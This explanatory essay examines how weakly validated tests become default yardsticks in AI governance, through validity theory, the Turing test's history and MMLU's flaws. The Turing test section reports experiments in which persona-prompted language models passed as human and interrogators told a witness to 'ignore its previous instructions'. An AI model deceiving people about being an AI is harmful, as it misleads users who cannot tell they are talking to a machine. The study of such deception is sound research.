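# How well-known but weakly valid tests become default yardsticks in AI governance

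## Validity, proxies and how a test becomes the default

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance, contracts and company policies meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it depends on measurement. A regulator who wants stricter rules for dangerous models needs a way to identify them, and a company that buys hiring software needs a way to tell whether the software treats applicants fairly. Institutions can't observe danger or fairness directly, so they use tests. Some of the tests they use most are famous and easy to explain, but there is little evidence that they measure what their users think they measure.

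Seven such tests recur in laws, official reports, contracts and public forecasts. In the Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. Written exams score a model by how many questions with known answers it gets right. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare answers from two unnamed systems. The research organisation METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. Computing-power thresholds attach legal duties to a model according to the amount of computation used to train it. The four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines, compares the rates at which a hiring procedure selects people from different groups. Disengagement reports count the times a self-driving car on a public road drops out of autonomous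 mode and a human driver takes over.

The concepts for judging these measures come mostly from psychology and education, where researchers have disputed the meaning of test scores since the 1890s.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a magazine has to choose among applicants for a writing job and gives each one a typing test. The test is cheap, and the score is a plain number that stays stable, so an applicant who types quickly on Monday will probably type quickly on Thursday. *Measuring and Assessing Typing Skills in Writing Research* (Van Waes, Leijten and colleagues, 2021) described a standardised task in which people copy set material at a keyboard, and a comparison of first and repeat attempts indicated that the task was reliable. Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not it measures the right thing.

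Michelle Czajkowski, a language assessment specialist, reviews research on typing speed and writing quality in a blog post for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. In one study of timed university essay exams, faster typists tended to write more, and longer answers tended to earn higher grades, but there was no direct statistical link between typing speed and exam performance. In another study, of middle-school students, speed stopped affecting writing quality above roughly 20 words per minute. The average university student types about 41.5 words per minute. The middle-school study doesn't establish a threshold for adults, but if theirs is similar, the magazine would be ranking most of its applicants on a difference that doesn't affect how well they write.

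Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a test's scores. The typing test is reliable, but the interpretation "this person writes well" has very little validity. The same score would be much more relevant to a job transcribing recordings, though an employer would still need to consider the language of the test. Czajkowski types 80 words per minute in English, 64 in Dutch and 35 in Spanish. An employer who tested a Spanish speaker in English could easily mistake weak English for poor typing skill.

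In this example, writing ability is the construct, the quality that people want a test to measure. Intelligence, risk and fairness are also constructs. Typing speed is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. Most measurement of people or AI systems would be impossible without proxies, but they become a problem when nobody checks their connection to the construct.

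The usual test in AI research is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the classic benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what a model has to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit, the metric is the share of correct answers, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

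### Kinds of validity

Early psychologists generally treated validity as a fixed property of a test that one statistic could capture. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, that statistic was usually the correlation between test scores and some outside criterion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl thought this too narrow in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Their paper, which grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee, draws distinctions that are still the easiest introduction to the subject.

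Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with, or predict, an outcome that matters outside the test, called the criterion. Psychologists call it predictive validity when the outcome comes later and concurrent validity when the test and outcome are measured at about the same time. A tester can care only about the criterion and not about the test itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score may predict something the employer does care about.

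Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks properly sample the domain that interests the tester. The tester defines the domain, then samples from it systematically. A general medicine exam with questions only on the heart would lack content validity, even if doctors' scores on it predicted their later careers well.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. It becomes important when no single outcome or list of tasks adequately defines the quality being tested, as is usually the case with intelligence or risk. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example in which test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that coefficient is all there is to report. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence,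 because ambitious students also sweat at failure and X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The ambition interpretation predicts a different pattern, so it becomes less plausible.

The argument that a test measures a construct rests on a set of expected relations between constructs and observations, and among the constructs themselves. Cronbach and Meehl call this set a nomological network. If a theory of anxiety is too vague to predict any correlations, no result can count for or against an anxiety test.

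Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough bounds on the answer. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance (differences between scores) that they have in common. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound. The share that reflects creativity therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. This range is wide but more useful than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and Cronbach and Meehl insist that the task is to state a degree of validity.

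A test can measure its construct poorly in two main ways, which Samuel Messick calls construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). In the first, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In the second, something unrelated to the construct affects the scores. For example, heavy reading demands make a science exam harder for weak readers, and a familiar passage makes a reading test easier for people who already know the text. A language model has much the same advantage when its training data includes the exam questions. Messick holds that both problems are present in every assessment, so the useful question is how large they are.

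Both are easy to find in AI testing. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the systems, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context of use. Evaluations that leave out these factors may adequately measure what a model can produce in isolation, but they are almost inevitably too narrow to measure safety in use. A review of 445 benchmarks for language models also found that weaknesses in construct validity were common.

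### Valid for what?

The phrase "a valid test" is incomplete. In Cronbach and Meehl's words, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's reason is that a score depends on who is responding and in what circumstances, as well as on the test items, so a change in the people or the circumstances can change what the score means. Michael Kane, in a 2013 article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, separates the interpretation of a score from its use, and bolder claims about either need more support. A mathematics exam may give good grounds for concluding that a class has learned the syllabus without justifying a school in setting teachers' pay by the results. In Kane's account, evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use that builds on it, and rejecting the use does not necessarily refute the interpretation.

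The point matters a great deal when people give machines tests designed for humans. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that has been thoroughly validated on humans. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read or write, but nobody would conclude that dogs have no intelligence. The test lacks what Burden calls external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. With AI, a test can also overstate ability. A high mark in a bar exam is decent evidence about a law graduate, because humans who can pass usually have many other abilities that the exam doesn't test. For a language model, somebody has to show that connection separately.

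Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same idea as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. The most modest inference is that a model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind. The average error on the benchmark is a good estimate of the error on such examples if the evaluation data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Larger conclusions need further assumptions. To conclude from a good score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that "computers are getting better at recognising images", a researcher needs reason to think that performance carries over to other collections and that sorting photographs into fixed classes fairly represents image recognition.

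They adapt a procedure from educational testing to check such steps. The procedure is to state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In public debate about AI, the last step is the one people skip most often.

Some theorists, including Denny Borsboom and colleagues, argue that validity belongs to the test itself rather than to interpretations of its scores. They consider a test of an attribute valid if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. This definition is simple, and it separates the question of what a test measures from the question of whether people use it wisely. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible, because the causal view defines validity while the interpretive view explains how to argue for it. The interpretive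 view is more practical for governance, because institutions so often take a test built for one purpose and use it for another.

Messick and Kane also consider the consequences of testing when they evaluate a test. Messick treats bad consequences as a fault in the measurement only if they arise because the test is too narrow or contaminated. If they arise because the test accurately describes a real difference between people, what to do about them is a question of social policy. Kane adds that harmful consequences can make a use of a test unacceptable even when the interpretation of its scores is sound.

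Cronbach and Meehl place the burden of proof on the test. Until evidence supports it, they argue, practitioners are not justified in basing final decisions on it. At most, its scores may suggest ideas for other evidence to confirm. In the United States, three professional associations have jointly published standards for educational and psychological testing since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. Weidinger and colleagues judge that AI evaluation still falls well short of the systematic regimes in other fields.

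### Weak from the start, or worn out by use

Some tests are poor measures from the day an institution adopts them. The typing test for writers is one, and it would be a poor measure even if every applicant took it honestly. Other tests work for a while and then fail. Suppose the magazine replaces the typing test with a short essay on a set subject. At first the essays sort the applicants quite well. Then the subjects leak, tutors sell model answers, and within a few years the essays mostly show who paid for a tutor.

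This decay is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In its general form, the law is that a measure loses its value as a measure once people optimise for it. Cronbach and Meehl had already described the mechanism for a single pupil, drawing on the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if nothing else does. The same check works for AI. When developers train towards a benchmark and scores rise, evaluators can look for a matching rise in some outcome that nobody was training towards.

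The two failures call for different evidence and different repairs. To show that a test was weak from the start, a critic has to look at what its adopters knew, and the repair is usually a different measure. To show that a test has decayed, the critic has to compare how well its scores tracked outcomes at two dates, and new or secret questions may be enough to repair it. Many tests have both problems. A benchmark can also become less useful without any gaming, as MNIST did when nearly every good method scored close to perfect and the differences between their scores stopped meaning much.

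A measure that starts with weak support can still prove valid. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. Rising mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, and at first people could check it only against human touch, which is a poor standard. But observers agreed on their readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why the mercury rose. The thermometer became trusted by passing many such checks that it could have failed, which shows that a measure can end up better than the criterion that first justified it.

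### From famous test to legal threshold

Evidence is only one reason a test comes into use. Salience is how readily a test comes to mind, whether through fame, simplicity or press coverage. A default yardstick is the measure institutions use unless someone gives a reason to use another. Lock-in occurs when a measure stays in use because replacing it takes a lot of money or work, even when a better one exists. A test can be salient for decades without any institution relying on it, and an institution can easily drop a default if little else depends on it.

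According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, benchmarking became a default because a funder chose it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, paid for much early work on AI, and the researchers promised a great deal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of an artificial visual system in one summer. After years of disappointments and budget cuts, DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s they settled on concrete problems with public data, and scored each entry on data that its developers had not seen. This was a sensible way for a funder to measure progress on a defined task, and DARPA had the money and authority to make it the norm.

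People now use the same instrument to answer much broader questions. Weidinger and colleagues find that fixed benchmarks are used in companies' criteria for releasing models, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy debate, although they consider such benchmarks ill suited to revealing how systems perform in the real world. Cost is one obstacle to change. Anyone could download an older language benchmark and run it on a laptop within a few hours. Running HELM, a much broader suite from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for access to the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. There are several theories of why some measures spread and others do not, but they are easier to judge after looking at the cases.

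Institutions can commit themselves to a test in four degrees:

1. Officials cite it in reports, as international assessments of AI safety have cited METR's time horizon. A reader can still discount the figure, and the next edition can leave it out.
2. People use it to settle forecasts or contracts. Prediction markets have paid out on which company has the best AI model according to the Chatbot Arena ranking. The parties have agreed in advance that the number decides, so doubts about its meaning no longer affect who gets the money.
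3. Regulators require it in disclosures. California obliged companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to file disengagement reports, and a company had to produce the count whether or not its engineers thought it informative.
4. Legislators write it into law as a threshold. The result is a threshold metric, a measured quantity with a cut-off at which a legal duty or presumption begins. The European Union's AI Act does this with computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps in which engineers count computing work.

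A test need not pass through these degrees in order, and some tests enter the law without having been popular. Broadly, though, each degree makes a test harder to drop and makes its errors more serious. Kane's principle implies that the evidence for the test should grow stronger accordingly. A figure that is good enough for a chart in a report may be far too weak to decide which companies have a legal duty.

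The same questions apply to each of the seven tests: what people claim it shows, what it actually measures, who adopted it and why, what evidence there is that it is valid for that use, and what followed for the institution and for the behaviour of those tested. Some of the answers will be favourable, since a test that fails to measure one thing may measure something more modest quite well.

The seven cases were chosen because they are instructive, not at random, so they can't show how common weak tests are in AI governance as a whole. They also lack a comparison group of well-validated tests that institutions ignored or weak tests that never became widely used. The cases can therefore show how a weak test becomes the default, but not how often a test's fame matters more than the evidence for its validity.

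## The Turing test

The Turing test is the oldest of the seven tests and by far the most famous, but very little in law or policy depends on whether a machine passes it. It began as a thought experiment, and the figure that people later treated as its pass mark was originally a forecast.

### The imitation game and the 30% figure

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing argued that defining "think" by its ordinary use would reduce the question to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the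 version that later became standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

Turing's criterion is a comparison and includes no number. The number appears later in the paper, in a prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell person from machine fairly well.

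Readers turned the "70% right" in Turing's forecast into "30% wrong", and then treated 30% as the pass mark. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe distinguish the test from the forecast. The error rate, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges can all vary in the test, and only the forecast fixes them. Even Shieber (1994), a careful critic, blurred the two in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describing the forecast as a prediction that computers would be able to pass the test by the year 2000.

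Turing also claimed less for the game than people often suppose. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might lose because it thinks quite differently from a person, and replied only that nobody need worry about this if some machine did play well. On this view, playing well is a reason to call a machine intelligent, even though an intelligent machine might play badly.

### The Loebner Prize

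Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual prize for the most human-like program. The first contest was held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, with Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, as one of the referees. The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it limited each conversation to one announced topic and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". It recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and made sure that none had special expertise in computer science.

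Equipment failures left two human participants instead of four, alongside six programs. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines. Each judge ranked all eight participants from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed computers and the supposed people. On average the two humans ranked highest, but five of the ten judges put the best program on the human side of the line. Three judges put Cynthia Clay, one of the humans, on the computer side. She was chatting about Shakespeare, and at least one of these judges thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

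The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation". It used the same tricks as ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, which responded to keywords and repeated the user's words with the pronouns changed. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style, not a topic, and that it excuses nonsense because whimsical conversation doesn't have to make sense. He calls the strategy "Parry's finesse" after PARRY, an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, and one explanation is that evasive and irrelevant answers are typical of paranoia. When Shieber asked the winning programmer how he would unmask his own program, the programmer suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade.

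Shieber's main criticism is that, under the restrictions, passing the test no longer implied intelligence. Turing chose conversation because it can draw on almost any field of human activity, so a program that could talk about anything would have shown a great deal. The contest required only seven minutes of polite chat on a topic the program's author chose, which shows very little. The prize also had to be awarded every year, whatever the standard. Shieber compares it to a flying contest held in 1492, in which the first winner has springs on his shoes and the other contestants then build bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the aerofoil.

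None of this hurt the publicity. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and the winner advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the committee threatened to sue.

The programs did much worse with better-informed judges. The judges at the 2011 contest included a professor of artificial intelligence and a technology correspondent. No program fooled any of them, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), so the $25,000 silver medal was not awarded. In a junior contest on the same day, schoolboys had ten minutes with each program and identified the machine every time. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman entered that year but came eighth of nine in the qualifying audience vote and missed the final.

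### Eugene Goostman's 33%

Three years later the same chatbot made headlines around the world after a contest that the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges each held five five-minute sessions, typing to a person and a program at the same time. Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of the judges took it for the human. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) defined passing as being mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute conversations. Goostman had 33%, so the university declared that a machine had passed for the first time.

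Newspapers repeated the claim, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014). Some critics of the test did too. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the thirty judges, called the test outdated in an article for Communications of the ACM, but still described 30% as Turing's own criterion.

In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan was quick to point out that Turing never set a 30% boundary and only guessed at the rate machines would reach by 2000. Shanahan also complains that the character bent the rules, since nobody expects much from a 13-year-old Ukrainian writing in English. The programmer, Vladimir Veselov, had proudly said much the same, that the boy's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Parry relied on the same tactic, with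 a paranoid patient as its character.

Goostman's result is weak even as a test of the forecast. Nine of the thirty judges would have been exactly 30%, so one judge's opinion decided whether the event counted as a milestone or another failed attempt. According to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event, the program had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. If its true rate had still been 25%, it would have convinced ten or more of thirty judges by luck in about one contest in five. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 51%, a range that includes both a poor performance and judges doing no better than chance.

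### A controlled version of the game

Two cognitive scientists released much better evidence in 2025, in a preprint that *PNAS* published in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

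The AI systems were ELIZA and three large language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. In some or all of their games, the three models received a basic prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave context such as recent news. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer prompt that told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona because it had worked best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

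The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
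| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Under this rule, every machine would pass if bored interrogators guessed at random. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators in both groups, undergraduates and Prolific participants, recognised it far more often than chance would predict. They could not reliably recognise either model when it was prompted to adopt a persona, and both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than chance. With the basic prompt, both models' win rates were clearly below 50% among the undergraduates but not clearly different from chance among the Prolific participants.

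Because five minutes might be too short, the researchers ran a third preregistered study with 205 Prolific participants and 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Both models still passed, although interrogators had nearly three times as many messages to judge from. GPT-5's 59% was only marginally above chance.

This is a far stronger result than Goostman's. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games, compared with Goostman's thirty, and scored 73%, where 50% is a draw. The test was also close to the comparison Turing first described. Whether GPT-4.5 is intelligent is a separate question, and the results in the lower half of the table make it hard to answer with a simple yes.

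### What a win rate measures

ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s, had a win rate of 23%. GPT-4o, which can write working software and discuss almost any subject, had a win rate of 21%, a difference well within chance. If win rates measured intelligence even roughly, GPT-4o should have scored far higher than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen read the transcripts and found that many people chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI would. One interrogator thought an AI would not be so rude. By 2025 people had a clear idea of how a chatbot talks, and ELIZA's curt, evasive replies didn't fit it, while those of GPT-4o with only the basic prompt probably did. Some interrogators may also have been careless or gullible, which could explain part of the result.

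The tie is also weaker evidence of GPT-4o's ability than it seems, because the model never received the persona in this experiment. In an earlier study in which the interrogator talked to a single witness, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. That format is easier for the machine, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-4o could have scored much higher than 21%.

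The persona result is harder to reconcile with a test of intelligence. The same model, GPT-4.5, rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers added instructions about character and slang. Two systems with hugely different abilities also got the same score. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a model in a three-party game has to seem more human than an actual person, which superficial tricks alone can't achieve. This is a good defence of calling the result a pass, and it counts against any simple comparison with Goostman, whose character mainly served to excuse bad answers. But the persona brings out skill at acting a part, which is only one piece of what most people mean by intelligence.

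Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing the witness's style of language. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. By the same reasoning, judges in 1991 had mistaken Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. In Messick's terms, the test leaves out much of intelligence, and its scores partly reflect other things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which changes as people get used to machines.

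Critics often say, more harshly, that the test measures human gullibility. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, marking the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, largely agreed that it was time to retire the test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall as saying that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Others have objected that intelligent beings could fail the test. Moshe Vardi, then the magazine's editor, wrote in its pages in 2014 that a highly intelligent character such as Star Trek's Mr Spock would fail badly, and that Turing himself might have failed.

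Turing's defenders can fairly answer Vardi that Turing offered no definition of intelligence and never said that an intelligent machine must pass. They can also partly answer the charge of gullibility. Oppy and Dowe stress that the interrogator in Turing's game knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, and that a program would have to succeed over many trials. Most stories about people confiding in ELIZA involve users who weren't trying to detect a machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators who were trying to do so correctly identified ELIZA in about three games in four.

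Longer and more hostile questioning would also plausibly be harder for machines, but the evidence for this is limited. The 2011 Loebner judges beat every program, but those were old-fashioned chatbots. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games, a drop that could easily be chance, and interrogators in the longer study did no better in games with more messages. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, which suggests that technique may matter more than time, although skilled interrogators may just have been the ones who thought of these methods. Jones and Bergen suggest tests that last an hour or more, use expert interrogators and pay them for correct answers. Nobody will know how much harder such tests would be for current models until someone runs them.

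The test is much better evidence about deception. A regulator who wants to know whether ordinary people can tell a chatbot from a person in a short text conversation can treat this experiment as a nearly direct measure. People often can't tell, even when warned that one of the two is a machine. Those who meet a chatbot online usually get no warning and have no person alongside for comparison, so they may do worse. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference to accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity will solve the problem. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could keep up the pretence for weeks or use it to get someone's money.

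### The test in bills, statutes and forecasts

Legislators have occasionally written the test into their definitions of AI. The U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), a bill introduced that December, listed five kinds of AI. One was systems that behave like humans, such as any that could pass "the Turing test or other comparable test". The bill would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce, with the power to revise the definition. It would not have required developers to run a Turing test or attached any duty to passing one. The bill never became law, and LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after referral to committee. A second House bill, H.R. 4829, also named the test, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

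Gerke and Feldman's *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law* traces the definitions in these bills to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which sorts AI into systems that think humanly, think rationally, act humanly or act rationally. The Turing test belongs with the "act humanly" group. It probably reached Congress as part of this scheme, not because anyone had looked at the evidence and decided that the test worked.

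The definition that became law does not mention the Turing test. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, enacted in August 2018, also has five parts, which Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces in full. The third covers a system "designed to think or act like a human" and gives neural networks and cognitive architectures as examples. It appears to combine two items from the 2017 bill, without the Turing test. Human imitation remains, but the criterion is now what a system's makers designed it to do, so its performance against an interrogator is irrelevant. A system can also qualify under any of the other four parts, such as the one for systems that learn from experience.

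Federal agencies still use this definition. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted it by reference in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which governs how agencies use AI. PolicyRisk's reference page *OMB Memo M-25-21*, updated in May 2026, still describes the memorandum as the federal framework. One of OMB's notes on how to read the definition excludes systems whose behaviour follows only human-written rules, so in practice federal officials decide what counts as AI by looking at how a system works. The definition would therefore exclude ELIZA and include GPT-4o, although the two fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators about equally often.

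The test has a more active role on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For one of its best-known questions, forecasters predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. To qualify, a single system must meet four criteria, including reliably passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The other three criteria involve a test of language understanding, a mathematics exam and a video game. A companion question has a higher bar for general AI, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and tasks such as assembling a model car.

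These questions avoid Reading's mistake because they require the same system to do several other difficult things, so a chatbot with a clever persona can't settle them alone. Two hours of adversarial questioning is also far more demanding than five minutes of chat. One practical weakness is that somebody has to decide whether an experiment like Jones and Bergen's is the type of test that would have won a particular medal.

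The larger problem is that the Metaculus questions make passing the test a requirement, while Turing argued only that a machine that plays the game well deserves credit for intelligence. Under the Metaculus rules, a system that fails the Turing test does not count as general AI, however well it does at everything else. The game requires a machine to lie about what it is, so a model trained never to deny being an AI would fail at the first direct question, and the forecast would stay open.

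## Written exams: from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Written exams have had far more influence on decisions about AI than the Turing test. Their answers are known in advance, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's idea of how people talk. Developers quote exam scores when they launch models, and officials quote them to describe how fast AI is improving. The scores are usually decent evidence that a model can answer questions like those in the exam. Many people also read them as evidence of expertise or of the ability to do a job, but there is much less support for that.

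### How MMLU works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU, the best-known exam, because models kept catching up with existing tests (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The language benchmark GLUE came out in 2018 and a harder version, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models came close to human scores on each within about a year. Those benchmarks mostly tested language skills, but models trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books had also seen a great deal of law, medicine and history, which hardly anyone was testing.

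MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The test itself uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 for each subject. Researchers use the rest as examples or to adjust their settings.

To score a model, the tester gives it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then a new question that ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of this text, and the tester takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer.

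Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and untrained people recruited online got 34.5%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, got 43.9% overall, including 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, although no group of experts sat the exam. They used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates where they could find it, which was about 87% for the medical licensing questions, and made "an educated guess" for the other subjects.

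With so many questions, luck barely affects a model's total score. A score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,079), or about a quarter of a percentage point. This precision makes a leaderboard look convincing, but the standard error does not account for faulty questions or differences in how companies run the test.

### The standard figure at model launches

Researchers soon began to report MMLU scores routinely. *UL2* (2022), a paper on a new language model, reports 39.2% for the model and 27.5%, barely above chance, for an older one. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a score of 86.4%. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December with a score of 90.0% and said it was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU.

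The claim that Gemini had passed human level rested on a margin of 0.2 percentage points over the 89.8% estimate, which was itself partly guesswork. The comparison with GPT-4 also depended on the test procedure. Gemini scored 90.0% by generating 32 worked answers to each question and taking the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With five examples and a single answer, as in GPT-4's test, it scored 83.7%, behind GPT-4. Google gave both figures in its technical report but led with the higher one at the launch.

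MMLU was useful for marketing because it was free, it reduced 57 subjects to one number, and every rival already had a score. A company that left it out would probably have seemed to be hiding something. MMLU lost this position mainly because the scores got too high. By January 2026 the leading models all scored above 90%, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, no longer considers MMLU a strong signal of progress. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists even the harder MMLU-Pro as a legacy evaluation.

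### Wrong answers and leaked questions

Nobody had systematically checked MMLU's answers until Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 questions from each subject. The experts found faults in more than 9% of these 5,700 questions. Some subjects have far more questions than others, so the researchers adjusted for this and estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam was faulty. They published the checked questions as MMLU-Redux.

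Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sample. In 33% of the virology questions, the official answer was wrong, often because someone had copied the material badly from a textbook. One answer recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. A logic question treats two equivalent formulas as different, and an econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it.

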